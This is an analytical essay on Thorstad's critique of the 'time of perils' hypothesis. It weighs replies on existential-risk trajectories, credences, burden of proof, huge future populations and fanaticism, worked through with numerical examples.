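With so little evidence about later centuries, one might assume that risk will stay as it is until someone shows otherwise. Thorstad comes close to this view in a comment on his forum post. He argues that few quantities in nature follow the path the hypothesis requires, in which risk was moderate for a while, has risen, is still growing and will soon drop to almost nothing forever. He concludes that people should give the hypothesis very little probability until they hear an argument for it.

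One reader replied that any view open to a pessimist is surprising. Risk can't always have been high, since at 20% per century humanity would have had about one chance in 10^194 of lasting 200,000 years. So a pessimist must accept that risk rose sharply not long ago. Risk could then stay high or come down, and the reader saw no reason to find a fall much stranger than continued high risk.

Another reader argued that if big changes in risk are rare, the next few centuries will probably resemble this one, and that slow oscillations and many random walks would also tend to leave risk high for a long time. The first reader accepted part of this, but compared existential risk with dangers to individuals. Someone who survives a shooting or an infection usually returns to near their earlier level of risk, and hardly anyone faces a one-in-four chance of death repeatedly. But the most demanding versions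 of the hypothesis require risk to fall far below its level before the danger, and that seldom happens to individuals.

These comparisons can't settle much, because a shooting briefly disturbs an otherwise stable life, whereas new weapons stay in the world. The second reader thought the comparisons had little value because they ignore technology, which drives the risk. That seems right, since the shape of a risk curve is a poor substitute for knowing what causes the risk.

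The claim that existential risk will stay constant and high is itself bold. At 20% per century, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of avoiding an existential catastrophe for 50 centuries. Anyone certain of that rate must be more than 99.99% confident that a catastrophe will happen within 5,000 years, and must also be confident that nothing people invent or agree on in that time will change the risk much.

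Lower rates lead to similar conclusions over longer periods. According to the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the 0.1% annual risk in Stern's review gives less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. A constant annual risk of one in 10,000 gives only about a 10^-43 chance of lasting another million years, according to *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on the forum.

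Thorstad can accept most of this, because his criticism doesn't depend on a constant 20% risk. On the much more modest prediction that risk falls to 1% per century and stays there, humanity would have a 61% chance of lasting 50 centuries, and a cut in today's risk would still be far from astronomically valuable on his models. But humanity's chance of lasting a thousand centuries would be only about one in 23,000.

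There is also some case for treating rising risk as the default. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, predicts that further breakthroughs will make even more devastating weapons possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has raised the hazard rate so far, hoping for a reversal may seem naive. But the trend is hard to project. On Ord's estimates, the hazard rate has risen about eighteenfold since the last century, and another rise of that size would make the risk next century about 96%. Predicting such a rise requires at least as much defence as predicting that risk will fall.

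### Why expected risk falls with survival

Nobody knows the true level of risk, and this uncertainty changes what people should expect of later centuries. Ord's paper is about the Lindy effect, the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have longer futures ahead of them. Ord shows that this effect can occur even when the hazard rate is constant and things do not become more robust with age, provided that nobody knows the rate.

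Suppose the hazard rate k is constant and equally likely to have any value between 0 and K. The chance of surviving to time t is the average of e^(−kt) over those values:

(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

For large t, this is approximately 1/(Kt), and the expected hazard rate of a survivor is about 1/t. The longer something survives, the less likely it is to have one of the higher rates. Ord describes this change as "in the observer, not in the object". An atom of an unknown radioactive isotope does not become more stable over time, but the longer it goes without decaying, the more reason an observer has to think the isotope is relatively stable.

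Uncertainty about the hazard rate makes long survival far more likely than a single best estimate suggests. If the rate were exactly 0.2 per century, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 50 centuries. If the rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but the chance of lasting that long is one in 20.

*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes the same point about a shorter period. If the chance of nuclear war is known to be 5% every year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is only 0.6%. A forecaster who starts at 5% but lowers the estimate as peaceful years go by would put that chance at 17%. With more realistic figures, allowing for such updates lowers the probability of a war within the century from 76% to 57%.

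In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result about discount rates. If the right rate is uncertain, the average over long periods approaches the lowest plausible rate, because higher rates soon contribute almost nothing to the average. *The discount rate is not zero* reports wide agreement that something like this is correct, though economists dispute why and under what conditions.

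The effect on survival estimates can be large. *Extinction risk and longtermism* contrasts Stern's 0.1% a year with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the true figure is at least ten times lower. Someone who gives even odds to 0.1% and 0.01% should put humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 18%. Someone certain of Stern's figure should put it below one in 22,000.

Uncertainty alone does not guarantee that expected risk will fall. If the hazard rate has a minimum, expected risk stops falling as it nears that minimum. The effect of uncertainty survives when the hazard rate grows as a fixed power of time, but Ord shows that it disappears when the rate grows exponentially. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate would grow exponentially if people never gave up a larger share of consumption for safety.

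### Why that fall may add no value

A simple example shows how far this argument can support pessimism. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that risk is 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. The table shows how their expectations should change if humanity keeps surviving.

| Centuries survived | Probability that risk is 20% | Expected risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
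| 5 | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 0.0015% | 0.1% |

Expected risk falls a hundredfold in the last column, just as it would in a time of perils. But the actual danger stays constant in both possibilities, whether humanity was safe all along or survived by luck.

That greatly affects the value of acting now. On the Simple Model, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v at any constant level of risk, so it is worth 0.1v under both possibilities, whatever their odds.

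Averaging the reduction in risk and the value of survival separately, then multiplying the averages, overstates the value of the cut. The cut removes about one percentage point of risk on average. Survival is worth 5v if risk is always 20% and 1,000v if it is always 0.1%, or about 500v on average. Multiplying the two averages gives 5v. A reader of Thorstad's post warned against this mistake, describing it as "borrowing" the reduction in risk from permanently vulnerable worlds and the long future from permanently safe ones, when no single world in this example has both.

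The same reader's best thought experiment has a related problem. In it, you go to sleep now and wake up in the 41st century. Most people would probably expect to find a world less dangerous than a pessimist thinks ours is. But whoever wakes up knows that people survived for 2,000 years, which is evidence that the danger was never that great. As another reader replied, this doesn't mean that we, who have yet to live through those years, can expect risk to fall.

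Suppose instead that risk this century is definitely 20%, and that from the next century onwards it is equally likely to stay at 20% or drop to 0.1%. The 10% cut removes two percentage points in both cases. Survival is worth 5v if later risk stays at 20% and 1,000v if it drops, so the cut is worth about 10v on average. This is a hundred times as much as before, although the odds on later risk are the same. The difference comes entirely from the possibility that later centuries will be much safer than this one.

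Uncertainty about present risk does not always remove that gap. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that some suspected dangers may not exist at all. Superintelligent AI, for example, may be impossible, in which case it poses no risk in any century. Suppose there is an even chance that it is impossible. If it is possible, introducing it carries a one-time 40% risk this century. Either way, the risk in each later century is 0.1%. Expected risk this century is again 20%, and a 10% cut is worth about 20v, just as it would be if the risk were known to be 20% now and 0.1% later. The value of the cut depends on how safe later centuries would be if this one is dangerous, and humanity's past survival offers almost no evidence about that.

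## Who bears the burden of proof, and how much a small probability matters

Since past survival is weak evidence about later centuries, people have to choose a credence, or subjective probability, for the time of perils hypothesis on other grounds. Thorstad thinks this credence should be almost zero until someone supplies a good argument for the hypothesis. His critics reply that a small credence is enough to matter, because so much would be at stake if the hypothesis were true.

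### Ruling high stakes in

Richard Yetter-Chappell replies to Thorstad in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) that someone can be 99% confident in a model on which little is at stake and still face high stakes in expectation. If a project is worth one unit on that model and a million units on a rival model with 1% credence, its expected value is about 10,000 units, nearly all of it from the rival model. His reply therefore does not depend on showing that risk will probably fall.

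Chappell builds on a 2010 paper by Ord and colleagues about calculations that yield tiny probabilities of disaster. If a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation is flawed, the actual risk depends mostly on how likely disaster is if it is flawed. Chappell thinks that, similarly, a credible model in which humanity has a short future is not enough to dismiss the value of a long one.

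He accuses Thorstad of picking the most likely model and calculating expected value from it alone, a mistake he later named the "best model fallacy". He cites the 2022 working paper, in which Thorstad calls the hypothesis probably false and then concludes that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Under expected value theory, the hypothesis being probably false is not enough to support that conclusion.

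Chappell is right that even a small probability of the hypothesis can matter a great deal, but Thorstad had already accepted this. In a comment under his 2022 forum post, Thorstad agreed that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. The two disagree about how much credence the strong versions deserve.

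### The time of carols

Thorstad answered in December 2025 with *Epistemics (Part 10)*, which describes a "nontrivial probability gambit". Longtermists who use it do not answer his criticisms of a claim, but still assign the claim enough probability to save their conclusion. He thinks a claim that starts out implausible and has little evidence behind it does not warrant a credence of 1%.

Thorstad compares the gambit to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any cost. A standard objection is that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's parody is the "time of carols" hypothesis, in which somebody ties up all future people and makes them listen to Christmas songs forever. In another version, a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. Thorstad would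 readily give the carols a probability below 10^-100. He says people should not answer such stories by inventing cheerful ones to balance them, because the only useful question is how plausible each story is.

Thorstad also argues that most strong claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because they exclude one another. At most a hundred mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of 1%. He does not find it obvious that the demanding version of the hypothesis, in which risk falls steeply and permanently, has a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-15.

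This argument depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Any single story that gives the exact level of risk in every future century is very improbable, but the claim that risk falls at least a thousandfold within five centuries and stays that low covers an enormous number of such stories, and their probabilities add up. David Mathers, a commenter on the post, compared the time of perils to the prediction that there will be cars on Mars in 2120, and the time of carols to the prediction that there will be a crate-stacking robot there nicknamed Carol.

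Mathers thought a more important difference was that people generally want to stay alive, and many will work to reduce the danger, whereas hardly anyone wants compulsory carols. That is a reason to take the hypothesis more seriously than an arbitrary story about the future, though it doesn't show that their efforts will succeed.

Chappell answered that he had allowed for cases like the carols. His original argument makes an exception for possibilities that cancel the high stakes by reversing them, but he does not think the carols are remotely credible enough to do that. He also complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and had used 1% as an illustration for readers who already find the hypothesis somewhat plausible.

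A commenter called TFD replied that the exception is larger than Chappell suggests. An expected value adds up every possible outcome, so many moderately bad possibilities could together cancel one very good one. On this view, nobody can show that the stakes are high from one favourable scenario without considering the others. Chappell agreed that people should ideally model everything, but defended his rule as a heuristic for those who can't.

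The dictator example is a bigger problem for Chappell than the carols example, because pessimists take the danger of permanent tyranny seriously. Suppose survival brings a 1% chance of a vast good future and a 0.9% chance of an equally vast bad one. The bad future then cancels nine-tenths of the expected benefit. If the chance of the bad future is only 0.01%, the loss is negligible. So the defender of the hypothesis also needs some reason to think a long future would probably be good.

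#### Whose starting point counts

Chappell also objects to where Thorstad places the burden of proof. He thinks Thorstad treats his own starting probabilities as the default and expects anyone with different ones to justify them, which Chappell calls "stacking the deck". Chappell finds Shulman's case for lasting safety reasonably plausible, and regards Thorstad's confidence that what Shulman describes won't happen as the more extreme view.

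On the podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, Thorstad largely agreed with this diagnosis. He said the disagreement is entirely about priors, the probabilities people assign before seeing the evidence. When he talks with effective altruists, they usually agree within an hour that there is little evidence for claims like the time of perils hypothesis. He then calls the claims crazy, they call them plausible, and neither side has further reasons to give.

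One of the podcast's hosts pointed out that a correct forecast of air travel and Moon landings would have sounded absurd in 1750, and compared such true predictions to needles in a haystack. Thorstad replied that what matters is how likely people are to recognize a needle and how likely they are to mistake hay for one. His reply is a good reason to distrust any particular vision of the future, including a detailed account of how risk will fall, but a weaker reason to be confident that risk won't fall in some way nobody has described.

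Who bears the burden of proof depends on what each side wants to establish. Pessimists who assert the astronomical value thesis need to argue that the credence that risk will soon fall sharply is high enough to support it. Thorstad can point out that they haven't done this without giving a number of his own. But someone choosing between malaria nets and biosecurity has to act on some estimate. They can't assume by default that risk will persist, and a credence of 10^-15 needs as much defence as a credence of 1%.

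### How low a credence can reasonably go

In the comments on his August 2022 forum post, Thorstad suggested that without an argument for the hypothesis, people might give it a probability below one in a million, or even one in a billion. He also used one in 100,000 as an example of what a longtermist might concede. One reader thought even that figure was badly miscalibrated and offered him a bet. Thorstad would pay $2,000 if, within ten years, he came to consider the hypothesis more likely than not, and would win $1 otherwise.

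The odds follow from the rule that rational people should not expect their credence to move in a particular direction. If Thorstad's credence is now one in 100,000, his future credence must also average one in 100,000, so the chance that it will ever exceed one half is at most one in 50,000. His expected loss on the bet would then be at most four cents, against a nearly certain gain of a dollar.

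Another reader objected that Thorstad might change his mind for cultural reasons unrelated to the truth. The first reader replied that when direct evidence is hard to get, a theory's originator disavowing it after reflection is among the better evidence available. The bet shows that such a low credence commits a person to being nearly certain that no persuasive argument will turn up in a decade, though it can't test whether risk will fall.

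*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. If he is right, longtermists do not need to rely on tiny probabilities.

Toby Crisford, commenting on Chappell's post, argued that a charge of overconfidence can apply to both sides. A 10% credence in the hypothesis seems modest, but someone who holds it must also give a tiny figure for the risk in the 50th century if humanity survives that long, which seems overconfident.

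The figure is less suspicious than it looks, because surviving 49 centuries would be strong evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that risk will fall to 0.01% per century after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% per century permanently. If humanity reached the 50th century, that person should be more than 99.9% confident that risk had fallen, and should put the risk in that century at about 0.015%.

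Crisford soon withdrew the objection for a different reason. He had noticed that the expected length of the future is infinite even if risk falls only in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. For example, the risk in the thousandth century could be one in a thousand, an estimate that does not sound overconfident.

This concedes too much, because the total grows extremely slowly. If risk starts at 20% and is 1/(n + 4) in the nth century, humanity can expect only about 58 more centuries within the next billion years. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1.5v, which is 15 times its value on the Simple Model but far from astronomical. If the value of each century also grew linearly, the same cut would be worth about a million v. So a plausible, gradual decline in risk makes the cut astronomically valuable only if the value of each century also grows, which is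 a further claim to defend.

### Credence and depth of safety

How much a small credence matters depends on how safe the later centuries would be. The table uses the time of perils formula with a present risk of 20%, a perilous period of two centuries and a 10% cut in this century's risk. It assumes that if the hypothesis is false, risk stays at 20% and the cut is worth 0.1v.

| Post-peril risk per century | Hypothesis certain | 1% credence | 1 in 100,000 credence |
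|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16v | 0.26v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 1.7v | 0.1v |
| 1 in a million | 16,000v | 160v | 0.26v |
| 1 in a billion | 16 million v | 160,000v | 160v |

With a post-peril risk of 0.01%, the lowest in Thorstad's own table, a credence of 1% makes the cut worth about 1.7v. That is 17 times its value if risk never fell, but hardly astronomical. With a credence of one in 100,000, the value is almost the same as if risk never fell. Chappell's principle is therefore not enough to defend these versions of the hypothesis. It needs a much lower post-peril risk, such as Shulman's one in a million, for which a 1% credence gives about 160v.

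A credence of one in 100,000 gives a large value only in the bottom row, where humanity would last for 100 billion years on average. The Earth should stay habitable for only about a billion years. If people never left it and later centuries were no more valuable than this one, the cut could be worth at most 160,000v even if the hypothesis were certain, and about 1.7v at a credence of one in 100,000.

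The cut is worth much more if value grows over time. With cubic growth and a later risk of 1% per century, it is worth nearly ten million v if the hypothesis is true, so even a credence of one in 100,000 makes it worth nearly 100v. But that credence must then be in both the fall in risk and rapid expansion into space.

Nobody can therefore defend a 1% credence that risk will fall sharply without saying how far it will fall. A fall to 0.1% is much easier to believe than a fall to one in a billion. Suppose someone gives 1% credence to a fall to 0.01%, one in 10,000 to a fall to one in a million, and one in ten million to a fall to one in a billion. Each possibility adds 1.6v, and the whole cut is worth about 5v. If the last credence rises to one in 10,000, that possibility alone adds 1,600v. The value of the cut then depends almost entirely on the most extreme possibility, for which people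 have the least evidence.

There is some reason to think that, as we consider lower levels of risk, our credence in reaching them should fall more slowly than the risk itself. A method that makes civilization fairly safe might easily make it much safer. For example, an institution run by AI could add more copies of its systems to catch errors. But extra copies or settlements don't protect against disasters that defeat all of them at once, so the probability of reaching very low risk depends on how far people can remove these shared dangers.

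#### Whether the action reaches the long future

The calculation also assumes that someone can remove a tenth of this century's risk, and that the people saved would then have the same prospects as other survivors. One commenter on the gambit post imagined an intervention that only postpones extinction by a second. With ten billion people alive, that would add about 317 years of human life in total, however long humanity could have lasted if extinction had been prevented.

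Chappell replied that such cases don't affect his argument, because the high expected value comes from cases where averting extinction secures a long future. The commenter thought it very implausible that a given effort could decide whether a world has an astronomically valuable future or one worth almost nothing. That seems too pessimistic about a single dangerous event that people might prevent, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. But a general credence in the time of perils hypothesis does not establish that any particular project would make this difference.

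### The argument from huge populations

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that the number of possible future people is large enough to make up for low credences. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, he starts from Bostrom's estimate that there could be 10^52 happy people. If this estimate has only a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is still 10^48. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then add 10^28 lives in expectation.

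He allows generously for Thorstad's criticisms by supposing only a 10% chance that humanity can reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that people saved from one catastrophe would get there before another killed them. Together these divide the value by 100, which still leaves 10^26 lives. To bring the benefit below a single life, the probability of the huge population would have to be under 10^-32 even before that allowance.

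Bentham's Bulldog also argues that even a civilization that destroyed itself after 10,000 years might first have created immense numbers of happy digital minds. He thinks 10^52 is too low an estimate of the expected population, because there may be a one-in-a-trillion chance that the number of happy minds could grow exponentially with the energy available. He adds that any chance of infinitely many happy minds makes the expected number infinite.

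He distrusts replies that assume the probability of a future falls in proportion to its value, because anyone with a little credence in a slower fall will still get an enormous expected value, as the credences in the last example show. But a commenter called Arepo pointed out that expected payoffs often decline as the promised rewards get larger. A stranger who promises a million dollars is probably less than a thousandth as likely to pay as one who promises a thousand. There is no general rule about how fast probability must fall, so one has to examine how each hugely valuable future would come about.

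Arepo objected more sharply to the infinite version. If any chance of infinite value makes an action infinitely valuable in expectation, then every action is infinitely valuable, because that chance exists whatever people do. The comparison with malaria nets then no longer favors work on existential risk. The finite version also has very strange implications, since a story about exponentially many minds with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true would outweigh everything people know about pandemics and AI. A similar story about miserable minds could outweigh that one.

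Another commenter, mhendric, observed that the defence changes the case for longtermism. The original case was that dangerous technology threatens a large future. The new case adds that some technology, if people use it well, will remove nearly all other risks, and that there is a small chance of an enormous population. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming, including some charitable funders, may find the new case much less attractive.

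### Multiplying eighteen premises

Another way to estimate the credence is to split the hypothesis into parts, as Rethink Priorities does with its 18 premises for the argument from AI. A footnote illustrates the calculation by assuming that all 18 are necessary, equally likely and independent. If each has a 50% chance of being true, the probability that all are true is 0.00038%, or about one in 260,000. At 75% each, it is 0.56%. The footnote's figure for 25% is a misprint and should be about 0.0000000015%, or one in 69 billion.

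Small disagreements about each premise thus produce large differences in the combined credence. A combined credence of 1% requires a probability of about 77% for each premise, while a credence of one in 100,000 requires only about 53%. Two people could therefore both think every premise more likely true than false, yet differ by a factor of 1,000 on the conclusion.

But the calculation can easily mislead, as Rethink Priorities itself warns, citing the "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone makes a conclusion look improbable by dividing it into many steps and giving each a middling probability. Because many of the premises are correlated, each one's probability should be estimated assuming the earlier ones are true. Suppose the first premise has a probability of 50%, and each of the other 17 has a probability of 95% if all the earlier ones are true. The combined probability is then about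 21%, which is about 55,000 times the figure for independent premises.

Some of the premises may also be unnecessary. One is that humanity will not encounter aliens, but any it meets might be friendly. Others affect how good the future would be more than how safe. Rethink Priorities also leaves out routes to safety that don't involve AI, and these would add to the total probability.

The same method can make persistent risk look improbable. If mature technology, wealth, wisdom, space settlement and aligned AI each had a 50% chance of making humanity safe, independently of the others, there would be only about a 3% chance that all five would fail. This estimate is just as unreliable, because a world that can't agree to control AI would probably have trouble with other dangers too.

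Rethink Priorities concludes that it is reasonable to give its version of the argument a low credence. Anyone who relied on that version alone would have to base their decisions on probabilities below 1%. Listing the premises helps identify which ones people doubt most, but multiplying their probabilities does not show whether the right credence is closer to 1% or to one in 100,000.

### Shedding zeroes

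Thorstad does not expect doubts about the time of perils to defeat longtermism on their own, so he combines them with other doubts, a strategy he calls shedding zeroes. If a longtermist starts out thinking that the best work on the far future is 10^15 times as valuable as the best work on present problems, a credence of one in 100,000 in the time of perils removes five zeroes. Doubts about whether the long future would be good remove one more, as do doubts about whether the right moral theory gives it so much weight. In his 2022 comments, Thorstad thought uncertainty about the time of perils might remove between three and ten zeroes.

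*Epistemics (Part 10)* compares the reply that a 1% chance is enough to a card that people can't keep playing. If each use divides an advantage of 10^15 by 100, eight uses turn it into a disadvantage. This is a fair warning to anyone who dismisses one objection after another this way.

Uncertainty about how many people there could be, or how valuable their lives could be, may also add zeroes to the estimate, as Bentham's Bulldog insists. The discounts can also overlap. Someone who has already lowered their estimate because a permanent tyranny might rule the future should not lower it again for the same tyranny under another heading. Whether the discounts remove all the zeroes depends on the starting figure, and the longtermists' figures differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

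### Fanaticism

Some people would reject these calculations even if every number in them were right. A decision theory is fanatical if it ranks gambles with tiny probabilities of very large values above much safer ways of doing good. Suppose you can either save a million people for certain or take a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving 10^30 people. The gamble saves ten billion lives in expectation, so expected value theory ranks it higher, although it will almost certainly save no one.

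In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. Chappell avoids the conclusion that you should hand it over by giving the promise a vanishingly small credence. He considers the time of perils hypothesis far more credible than the mugger's promise, but he accepts that people may sincerely give that hypothesis a vanishingly small credence too.

Others would ignore any probability below some threshold. Thorstad mentions thresholds of about one in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet), one in a million (the mathematician Émile Borel), and 5 × 10^-16 (the philosopher Bradley Monton). A 1% credence in the time of perils is far above all of these, and people insure their homes against fires less likely than 1%. The worry about fanaticism concerns the smaller probability that a particular action prevents a catastrophe and a long future follows.

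Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. They compare this with wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, which nobody considers fanatical even though the risk of death is one in a million. Thorstad replies that uncertainty about the time of perils and about moral theory makes the comparison less convincing, because it could easily push the probability below even Monton's threshold.

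It would take a lot more uncertainty to bring the chance of success below Monton's threshold. With a 1% credence in lasting safety, the chance that the billion dollars secures a long future is one in ten million, which is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds but 200 million times Monton's. With a credence of one in 100,000, the chance is one in ten billion, still 200,000 times Monton's.

The answer also depends on whose action one considers. If the effect is proportional to the money, a donor who gives $1,000 has a millionth of the fund's chance. At a credence of one in 100,000, the donor's chance is 10^-16, which is below Monton's threshold, while the fund's is well above it. A million such donors make up the fund, so under the threshold each of them should ignore a project that they may take seriously together. Thresholds in general have this problem. Thorstad has said he worries about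 fanaticism but knows of no non-fanatical decision theory that he likes.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that people who are unsure about fanaticism should mostly act as fanatics, because the stakes are much higher if fanaticism is correct. But this argument relies on comparing decision theories by expected value, the method that opponents of fanaticism reject for tiny probabilities.

Small credences also make it harder for longtermists to defend claims about what people ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high and there are no serious moral constraints, people ought to choose a near-best option, even if it requires some personal sacrifice. This argument supports work on the far future only if that work is much better than the alternatives. If low credences reduced its advantage from a factor of a million to two, it would still have the higher expected value,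 but people might no longer have a duty to put it ahead of their other commitments.
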